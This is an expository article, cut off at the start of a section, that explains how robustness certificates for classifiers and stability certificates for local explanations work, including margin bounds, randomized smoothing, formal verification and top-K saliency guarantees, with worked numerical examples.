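# Certified explanations and certified classifiers: what each certificate guarantees

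## Classifiers, local explanations and what it means to certify them

In machine learning, a certificate is a computed statement that a model has some property for every input in a given set, either with a proof or with a stated probability. The most familiar certificates are for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A robustness certificate for a photograph guarantees that no change to its pixels below a certain size will alter the label. Since 2019, researchers have built similar certificates for local explanations, which describe why a model gave its output on one particular input. Most local explanations give every input feature (a pixel, a word, a line in a loan application) a number for its importance. These are called attributions. Other local explanations only mark each feature as important or not.

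Certified classifiers respond to a finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Certified explanations respond to a later finding by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, that an equally faint change could transform the explanation without changing the label.

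### Scores, margins and perturbation balls

A classifier computes a score for every class, then picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. It is measured in units of score rather than distance, so multiplying every score by ten multiplies the margin by ten without moving any decision boundary. Converting a margin into a distance also requires a bound on how fast the scores can change, known as a Lipschitz constant.

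A model with two features is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let its score be

s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂),

and let the sign of s decide between a positive and a negative class. (This fits the general scheme if the positive class has score s and the negative class has score 0, so that the margin is the absolute value of s.) At the input (1, 0) the score is 1. The model predicts the positive class, with a margin of 1.

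A claim that a prediction survives small changes to the input needs a definition of "small". The usual choice is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance r of the original. In the l2 norm, distance is straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single feature. With two features, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square. A certified radius means very little without its norm, because the same change can have different sizes in different norms. The point (0.5, −0.5) is 0.5 away from (1, 0) in the l-infinity norm and 0.71 away in l2, and the discrepancy grows with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so a corner of its l-infinity ball is about 388 radii from the centre in l2.

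A classifier is robust on a ball around an input if it assigns the same class to every point in the ball. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), restates this as a minimisation problem, in which the classifier is robust if the smallest gap between the original class and any rival, anywhere in the ball, is above zero. For the two-feature model, this minimum can be computed exactly. Over the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), both terms of the score rise with their feature, so the lowest score is at the corner (0.5, −0.5) and equals 0.5 − 0.5 sin(1), about 0.08. Because this is positive, the prediction holds throughout the ball. At radius 0.6 it does not, because the corner (0.4, −0.6) scores about −0.07.

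### Three kinds of local explanation

The input gradient is the list of slopes of the score, one per feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it from the linear case, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight measures that pixel's influence. A neural network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates the network (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. For the two-feature model the gradient is (1, cos(2x₂)), which equals (1, 1) at (1, 0), so a tiny increase in either feature raises the score at the same rate.

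Removal-based attributions measure how a classifier's output changes when a feature is removed, rather than when it is changed infinitesimally. The simplest is occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one portion of an image after another with a grey square and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In tabular data, removing a feature means setting it to a neutral value, called the baseline. With a baseline of 0, removing feature 1 from the input (1, 0) lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing feature 2 changes nothing because it is already 0. Occlusion therefore gives the attribution (1, 0).

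Deleting features one at a time can mislead when features stand in for each other: if either of two words would be enough to trigger a label, deleting one of them has no effect, and both look unimportant. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deals with this by borrowing the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It starts with no features known, adds them one by one, credits each with the change in expected output on its arrival, and averages the credit over all possible orders. With d features, the credit of feature i is

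φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The credits and the starting value add up exactly to the model's output. In the two-feature model the features do not interact, so the order makes no difference, and Shapley credits measured from the baseline (0, 0) are again (1, 0).

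*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including SHAP and occlusion, differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. These choices can determine the result. For example, moving the baseline for feature 2 from 0 to −π/4 (about −0.785) raises its credit from 0 to 0.5, with the model and the input unchanged.

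A third approach fits a simple stand-in for the model. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many altered versions z of the input, runs the model f on each, and fits a linear function g by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The weight π(z) falls with distance from the original input, and Ω(g) penalises any g that uses too many features. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. They also warned that if the model is strongly curved even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit, which matters for certification.

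LIME switches words or patches on and off for text and images, but the same idea works directly on numerical features. If we fit a linear function by least squares to points drawn from a normal distribution centred at (1, 0), with standard deviation σ in each feature, the coefficient of feature 2 is e^(−2σ²). This equals 0.98 for σ = 0.1, 0.61 for σ = 0.5 and 0.14 for σ = 1.

The importance of feature 2 is therefore 1 by the gradient, 0 by occlusion, and almost any value in between by a linear fit. All of these values are calculated correctly. The gradient measures a rate of change, while occlusion measures an amount relative to a baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input converts rates into amounts and also gives (1, 0). Such disagreement is common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks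 in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A certificate for one of these vectors does not establish that it was the right vector to compute.

### Fragile explanations and three separate claims

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three attribution methods on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection: the gradient, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the input) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference input back through the network). They searched for changes too small to see that would shift the highlighted pixels without changing the label. They found such changes for all three methods, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one photograph of a truck, the most important region moved to a cloud above it. Random noise of the same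 size also disrupted the explanations, leaving on average less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after.

The cause is the curvature of the score. When an input moves by a small step δ, its gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear score has zero second derivatives, so its gradient is constant. Deep networks have a lot of curvature and many input dimensions, across which small effects can add up. The two-feature model shows the effect over a longer step. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 0.785) raises the score from 1 to 1.5, so the prediction becomes firmer, but the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and feature 2 drops out of the explanation. Researchers are still working on the problem nearly a decade after its discovery. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026)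 traces it to the same curvature and proposes another way of weighting gradients to suppress the noise.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found that LIME and SHAP, which use no gradients, also gave considerably different explanations for neighbouring inputs. Methods of this kind were, if anything, less stable than gradient-based ones. In their most striking example, though, the unstable explanations were gradient maps, which looked remarkably different for two almost indistinguishable photographs that a network assigned to the same breed of dog with probabilities 0.7308 and 0.7307.

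It is tempting to conclude that such explanations are wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues were careful not to. The gradient measures how sensitive the model is at one exact point, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation; it is the model's sensitivity that differs. Three claims need to be kept apart here:

- *The prediction stays the same.* Every input in the ball gets the class of the original.
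- *The explanation stays the same.* For every input in the ball, the explanation differs from the original one by no more than a stated amount.
- *The explanation is faithful.* It accurately reflects how the model behaves at the input in question.

An explanation can easily be stable when the prediction is not, or unstable when the prediction is stable. The attacks above change the explanation and leave the prediction intact. When a linear score is close to its decision boundary, a small change to the input can flip the class, but the gradient stays the same. Stability also doesn't make an explanation useful, since one that returns (1, 0) for every input and every model is perfectly stable and worthless. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about any attempt to optimise stability alone.

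Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should stay the same when the input changes slightly. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that two inputs can be close together without being similar to the model, and that a fair test compares explanations only between inputs with similar outputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, including the erratic parts, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the features the model relies on consistently. That seems right, and it makes a stability certificate more useful to the second person.

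Faithfulness is harder to pin down than either kind of stability, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare against. Researchers measure it by proxy. The infidelity of Yeh and colleagues is one such proxy. For an attribution φ at an input x it is

INFD(φ) = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input. The product I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and sums the results, which gives the drop in score that the attribution predicts. The inner bracket is the actual drop. The measure averages the squared difference between the two drops over a distribution of changes that the user chooses, and lower values are better.

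Infidelity depends heavily on that choice of distribution. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is the best possible attribution for changes to single features as the changes shrink towards zero, and that occlusion is the best (after multiplying by the input) when each change deletes one feature. For the input (1, 0), with both candidates read as slopes, if the perturbation I changes feature 2 by ±0.1, the gradient's (1, 1) has an infidelity below 0.000001, against 0.0099 for occlusion's (1, 0). If I changes feature 2 by ±1.571 (π/2), the score does not change, and the infidelities are 2.47 for the gradient and 0 for occlusion. If I deletes one feature at a time, both vectors have an infidelity of 0, because they differ only on feature 2, which is already 0, so deleting it has no effect.

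Two other measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness, which is how far the score falls when one deletes the features that an explanation selects, and sufficiency, which is how well the score holds up when only those features remain. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They do not consider this a defect of measurement, because a list of important features can mean either that the prediction depended on them or that they were enough to support it. The word "faithful" does not specify which, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. For instance, lenders in the United States must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and the rules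 and purposes behind that notice can settle some, but not all, of what the list should mean. Anyone who certifies faithfulness is certifying one measure of it and should say which.

### Tests, failed attacks and certificates

Tests, attacks and certificates are three common ways to support a claim about a whole ball of inputs. A test runs the model on some chosen inputs, and an attack searches the ball for the worst input it can find. Only a certificate guarantees the claim, because it covers every input in the ball.

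Suppose a tester checks the two-feature model at radius 0.6 by moving one feature at a time to its limit in each direction. The four scores are 0.4, 1.6, 0.53 and 1.47, all positive, so the model passes. But the corner (0.4, −0.6) belongs to the other class. A better search would find that corner immediately in two dimensions, but it might miss such a point in 150,528 dimensions. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a long run of defences that looked strong until someone improved the attack.

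Two terms from formal verification describe what a checking procedure can promise. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define them plainly: a verifier is *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same pair by the errors they exclude. Soundness rules out missed violations; completeness rules out false alarms. By these definitions an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds nothing is complete, because where no counterexample exists it will find none. It is not sound. (The attribution literature also uses "completeness" for something unrelated, the property that attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.)

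A certificate has to come from a sound procedure, but the procedure need not be complete. At radius 0.5, for example, a crude verifier might use only the facts that x₁ is at least 0.5 and that a sine is never below −1. It then computes that the score is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is correct but too loose to exclude a tie, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the prediction does hold.

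Most practical certificates are conservative in this way because complete verification takes too much computation. For the common networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), complete verification is NP-complete, and the known methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Li and colleagues describe attacks as overestimating the true robustness and incomplete verifiers as underestimating it. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the model is fragile or only that the bound is loose. The quickest way to tell is to look for an attack that succeeds just outside the radius, since finding one shows that the model is fragile.

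Explanations can be certified in the same way. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) computed a lower bound on how many of the K most important pixels would remain among the top K under the worst perturbation in an l2 ball. They used a bound because finding the exact number is probably intractable for modern networks. Like the certificates from randomized smoothing, which averages a model over noisy copies of its input, the bound is computed from random samples, so it holds with a stated probability.

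Even a sound certificate has limits that its radius does not show. The proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds, and its result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Szász and colleagues proved that a bound on the exact network need not hold for the deployed one, and they deliberately built networks whose behaviour differed between the two. A certified prediction can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, its certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction for all nearby inputs.

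## What a robustness certificate for a classifier guarantees

Researchers compute the certified radius of a prediction in three main ways: they divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant, take a vote among the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, or run a verifier on the network. The methods differ in how much computation they need and how certain the answer is. Voting also changes the model being certified.

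### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L times r. Suppose that a classifier's scores F(x), one per class, have Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, and that the classifier predicts class y at x with margin M. Then, as Brau and colleagues set out, the prediction stays the same for every change δ whose length ‖δ‖ is below

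R = M / (√2 L).

To prove this, let a = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores, which has length at most L‖δ‖. The gap between class y and a rival j changes by a_y − a_j. Two entries of a vector can differ by at most √2 times its length, with the extreme case occurring when one score falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Since the original gap was at least M, the new gap is at least M − √2 L‖δ‖, which is positive when ‖δ‖ is below R, so no rival can overtake y.

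In the two-feature model, s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂), the gradient is (1, cos(2x₂)). Its length never exceeds √2, so √2 is a Lipschitz constant for s. Because s is already the gap between the two classes, the radius is |s| divided by this constant, without the extra √2 in the general formula. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives this two-class form. At (1, 0) the radius is 1/√2, or 0.707. Applying the general formula to the pair of scores (s, 0) gives only 0.5. Both radii are valid for the same model, and the second is smaller only because the general formula allows for both scores changing.

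The nearest point on the true decision boundary is about (0.372, −0.420), at a distance of 0.755. The certified radius is smaller than this distance because it is calculated using the steepest possible slope for the whole path, while the actual slope along that path drops from 1.41 to 1.20.

A bound on curvature, or how fast the slope changes, recovers some of the loss. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, minimise ½‖z − x‖² + η s(z) over all inputs z, for a chosen weight η. Since s is zero on the boundary, the minimum is at most half the squared distance to the boundary. If the curvature of s has known bounds, the problem is convex for a certain range of η, which makes the minimum easy to find. In the two-feature model, the second derivatives lie between −2 and 2, which allows η up to 0.5 and gives a lower bound of 0.741 on the distance.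 When the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is the closest boundary point to x. On MNIST handwritten digits, Singla and Feizi found such points for 44% of images with a two-layer network but only 20% with four layers. Their curvature bound requires smooth activation functions, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

Once L is known, computing the margin certificate takes a single run of the network. Finding a usable L for a deep network is much harder, and the usual solution is to design the network so that L is 1.

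### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. It starts from any base classifier f and defines a new classifier g, which returns the class that f most often assigns to x plus random noise. The noise is normal, with standard deviation σ in every feature. Let p₁ be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction of g stays the same for every change of l2 length below

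R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst base classifier that would still produce these probabilities at x. For a given change δ, that classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. The radius is the distance at which the top class would lose the vote under that classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p₁ and p₂ alone.

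*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which shows that smoothing also provides a Lipschitz guarantee. Let p(x) be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to a particular class. Its slope in a direction u is 1/σ times the average of X·u over the draws that land in the class, counting all other draws as zero, where X is the noise in units of σ. Among all classifiers with the same p, this slope is largest when the class occupies the region where X·u exceeds a threshold set by p. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the normal curve. Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the φ terms cancel when the slopes are multiplied, and the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ whatever f is.

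The gap between two such scores therefore has Lipschitz constant 2/σ, and dividing the gap by this constant gives Cohen's radius. In the example, the gap is 2.56 and the constant is 4, so the radius is again 0.64. This is the margin certificate with a constant that comes from the noise instead of the network.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, not to the original model f. If we smooth the two-feature model with σ = 0.5, f classifies about 95.3% of noisy copies of (1, 0) as positive, which gives g a certified radius of 0.84. This radius is larger than the distance from (1, 0) to f's boundary, which is 0.755. At (0.35, −0.43), which is 0.78 from (1, 0), f predicts the negative class while g still predicts the positive one. Certifying g and then deploying f therefore gives no guarantee at that point.

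Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound L on p₁. It uses 1 − L as an upper bound on p₂. If L is above one half, the procedure returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(L); otherwise it abstains. They set the error probability α to 0.001, so there is at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large.

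For the same rate of agreement, more copies give a larger radius. If 90% of them agree and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.63 with 100,000 copies but only 0.38 with 100. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. In 2019, computing a certificate for one full-size photograph took 110 seconds.

The error probability also applies to each certificate separately, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 can produce up to ten false certificates on average. Replacing p₂ by 1 − p₁ wastes information when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. With p₁ = 0.4 and no other class above 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5, but the shortcut gives no certificate. However, the full formula needs confidence bounds for every class that all hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, found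 that earlier papers had divided α among these bounds incorrectly, which undermined their stated error probability. Giving each of c classes α/c is safe but very strict with 1,000 classes, so Delattre and colleagues pool the rare classes and bound them together.

The program that people run also differs from g. For an everyday prediction, it takes a smaller vote and abstains if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can make the program abstain by pushing the vote towards an even split. The certificate guarantees that the class g assigns won't change within that radius, but not that the program will return an answer.

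### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification checks whether any input in the ball gets a different class, without changing the model. Each unit in a ReLU network is linear on either side of zero, so if we knew which side every unit's input was on, the whole network would be linear and a linear program could do the check. This is difficult because n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

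*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints and applied it to the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Other exact methods write the network as a mixed-integer program, with binary variables that indicate whether each ReLU unit is active.

Katz and colleagues also proposed a proof that exact verification is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in it. The problem is to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output of a specified kind, such as a score that favours another class. It is in NP because, after correctly guessing which side of its threshold each unit is on, one only has to solve a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

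Exactly verifying a ReLU network is at least as hard as any problem in NP, because ReLU units can compute logical operations. The sum ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1, so a condition on the output can force each input to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). For three such inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is a logical "or", equal to 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding up many of these terms, with 1 − x standing for "not x", lets a question about the network encode 3SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a list of three-part conditions. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

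Relaxed verifiers give up completeness for speed. They replace each undecided unit by a region with straight edges that contains its true graph. For a unit whose input x lies between −1 and 1, the region runs from the true value max(0, x) up to the line (x + 1)/2. Suppose a network has the score 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with a separate unit computing each ReLU term. The score is always 0.3, but at x = 0 the relaxation allows one unit to output 0 and the other 0.5. The verifier can therefore prove only that the score is at least −0.2, and it returns "unknown". If it then splits the problem into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, both units are linear on each side, and it can prove that the score is 0.3 in both cases.

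Most of the strong verifiers use this kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, to get from loose bounds to definite answers. α,β-CROWN combines it with fast linear bounds computed on a graphics processor. It came first in this year's competition for verifiers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, so there was little to gain from guessing.

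### What the radius covers

All of these methods guarantee that the certified model assigns one class throughout the ball. For margin certificates and verification, this is proven, provided the arithmetic is exact. For smoothing, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model and holds with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee applies only inside the ball. At a distance of 0.71, the two-feature model's margin certificate gives no information, although the prediction does not change until slightly farther out.

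The certificate also does not include a reason for the prediction. Consider two linear models, one with the score x₁ and one with the score x₂ + 1. At (1, 0), both predict the positive class with a certified radius of exactly 1. The first model ignores feature 2 and the second ignores feature 1, but their certificates are identical, so a reader cannot tell from the certificates which feature mattered.

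### Certified robust accuracy

Researchers compare methods by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on the share that is correct and actually robust at that radius. The table gives recent results on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues, whose networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. The smoothing figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), in which Sun, Mao and Vechev ran a method by Carlini and colleagues that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying.

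| Data | Method | Ordinary accuracy | l2 radius | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra generated data | 92.7% | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, extra generated data | 92.7% | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 0.5 | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 1.0 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% |
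| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for larger radii | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 0.5 | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 1.0 | 52.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, and well above the 37% that Cohen and colleagues achieved in 2019. The comparison with LipNeXt is not entirely fair, because the smoothing pipeline uses large off-the-shelf models (a denoiser with 552 million parameters in front of a classifier with 305 million), while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet without extra data. Certification by smoothing also takes far more computation. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to process 10,000 noisy copies, while certification with LipNeXt takes one run of the network.

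A smoothing figure also depends on σ. A larger σ makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones. With 10,000 noisy copies the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, so the ImageNet model with σ = 0.5 has zero certified accuracy at radius 2. Sun and colleagues' own method chooses σ separately for each input. This is valid only if the choice stays constant throughout the ball, so they certify the choice as well, with a second round of smoothing. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities add. The method does well over a range of radii, but a fixed σ suited to a particular radius can do better there. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy is 48.0%, against 52.4% for the fixed σ in the table.

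Certified robust accuracy excludes both images that a classifier gets wrong and images that it gets right but cannot certify. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt misclassifies 43.0% of all ImageNet images and correctly classifies another 15.8% that it cannot certify, so 58.8% are excluded in total. Some of the correct but uncertified predictions may well be robust.

### How a certificate can mislead

Certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions, so computing it requires labels. A new input has no label, and its certificate doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. A wrong prediction can have a larger certified radius than a correct one. Suppose that a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 calls a wolf a husky, and that 99.9% of the noisy copies agree. The certified radius is 1.55, whereas a correct prediction with 90% agreement has a radius of 0.64. Anyone who used the radius as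 a measure of trust would trust the mistake more. The table doesn't show how many certified mistakes there are, because certified robust accuracy leaves them out.

The choice of norm also limits what a certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues note that an l2 change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 levels of brightness, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, the same change alters each by about two-thirds of a level. Brightening the whole photograph by 10 levels, which most people would barely notice, is an l2 change of 15.2, well beyond any radius in the table. Salman and colleagues convert l2 certificates into l-infinity ones by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of features. On ImageNet, this turns a radius of 1.5 into one level of brightness.

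Cohen and colleagues considered the worry that a fixed radius means less for a larger image. They answered that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so one can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. This argument addresses differences in resolution but not in brightness.

The opposite problem arises in tabular data. Suppose a loan application's features include annual income in dollars and the number of late payments. A certified radius of 0.7 in raw units covers a 70-cent change in income, which is too small to matter, but not one additional late payment. Rescaling the features changes what the ball contains, so whoever issues the certificate should state the units as well as the norm.

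Finally, the computation can be wrong. Underestimating the Lipschitz constant of the two-feature model as 1.2 would give a certified radius of 0.83 from the margin certificate, which extends past the true boundary at 0.755. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. They also report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a certifier for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius turned up at an even higher rate.

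Rounding causes a subtler version of the problem. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic and approximates the step that keeps its layers at Lipschitz constant 1, correcting the accumulated drift once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues observe that whether the constant holds then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding also causes difficulty for verifiers near a boundary. In earlier years the verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, and the judges could in principle have marked both correct. Under the 2026 rules, a refutation counts against a tool that claimed a proof only if it exactly meets the specification when a fixed version of standard software runs the network. A refutation still earns full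 points if its input is valid and its outputs miss the specification by at most 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the standard software rounds too.

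## Certifying that an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly

Making a classifier's predictions robust does little to make its explanations robust. Levine and colleagues attacked the gradient maps of two small networks that read handwritten digits, one of which had been trained to resist attacks on its predictions. In the robustly trained network, 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter stayed there after the attack, compared with 57.3% in the ordinary network. Explanations therefore need their own certificates, and whoever issues one must first define what counts as staying the same.

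### How many of the top features stay on top

A saliency map is an image in which brightness marks each pixel's importance, and people who look at one mostly notice its brightest parts. The certificate from Levine and colleagues therefore counts how many of the top K features stay in the top K under any change to the input of l2 length up to ρ.

Their method starts from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input to make the map less speckled. Before averaging, they drop the signs and divide each map by its largest entry, so that every score lies between 0 and 1. Let h[i] be the i-th largest averaged score and σ the standard deviation of the noise. At least i of the top K features stay in the top K if

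Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h[2K − i].

The smoothing theorem for classifiers also applies to any averaged score between 0 and 1, so Φ⁻¹ of each score changes by at most ρ/σ. One feature can fall by that amount while another rises by it, which is why the inequality contains 2ρ/σ. If the inequality holds, the i features that ranked highest still outscore every feature that ranked 2K − i or lower.

The second step is a counting argument. Suppose that fewer than i of the top K features survived. Then at least K − i + 1 features from below rank K would have replaced the others, and at least one of these replacements would have come from below rank 2K − i. The i highest features outscore that replacement, so they must also be in the new top K, which contradicts the assumption.

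Suppose K = 3, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, and the averaged scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55, with the rest lower. For i = 2 the left side is 0.86, which is above the fourth score of 0.55, so at least two of the top three features stay. The third score of 0.60 shrinks to 0.52 on the left side, which is below 0.55, so the bound cannot rule out that the third feature swaps places with the fourth.

Levine and colleagues estimate these averages from q noisy copies, and with probability p all n estimates lie within

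c = √(ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q)

of their true values. The comparison then has to allow for one score being c too high and the other c too low. The inventors of SmoothGrad suggested 50 copies. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values and p = 0.95, this makes c equal to 0.395, so one score must exceed the other by 0.79 before the certificate allows for any change to the input at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, hardly any pair of features can meet that. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031 and the required gap to about 0.06.

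Even then, the bounds for SmoothGrad guaranteed nothing. This is probably because of the scaling, since a few very large gradients set the maximum and leave the other scores bunched near zero. Levine and colleagues got useful bounds from a variant called Sparsified SmoothGrad. In each noisy copy, it gives a score of 1 to a fixed share τ of the pixels (those with the largest gradients) and 0 to the rest. It then averages these scores, so a pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top. A milder version caps the largest 1% of gradients at 1 and keeps the differences among those just below. It did almost as well, but without the cap the bounds guaranteed almost nothing, which is consistent with scaling being the cause.

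Sparsifying also allows a simple rule for choosing τ so that τn is half of K. With many noisy copies and a small ρ, every pixel that ranks in the top τn in at least half of the copies then stays in the top K. Such a pixel scores at least 0.5, so only pixels that score above roughly 0.5 could overtake it. The scores always add up to τn, so fewer than τn/t pixels can score above any level t, which means that fewer than about 2τn, or K, pixels could overtake it.

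The tests used 64 ImageNet photographs, a standard network called ResNet-50, a K of 20% of all pixels and ρ = 0.03. As with classifiers, a bound that guarantees almost nothing may just be loose, and the true overlap may be higher. For example, Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, never had a certified overlap above 0.023% on ImageNet, but under attack on the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs it held up about as well as the milder sparsified version.

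The guarantee compares the estimated map at the original input with the exact smoothed map at the changed input. But recomputing the map at the changed input gives another estimate, which has its own sampling error.

### A verdict for each pixel

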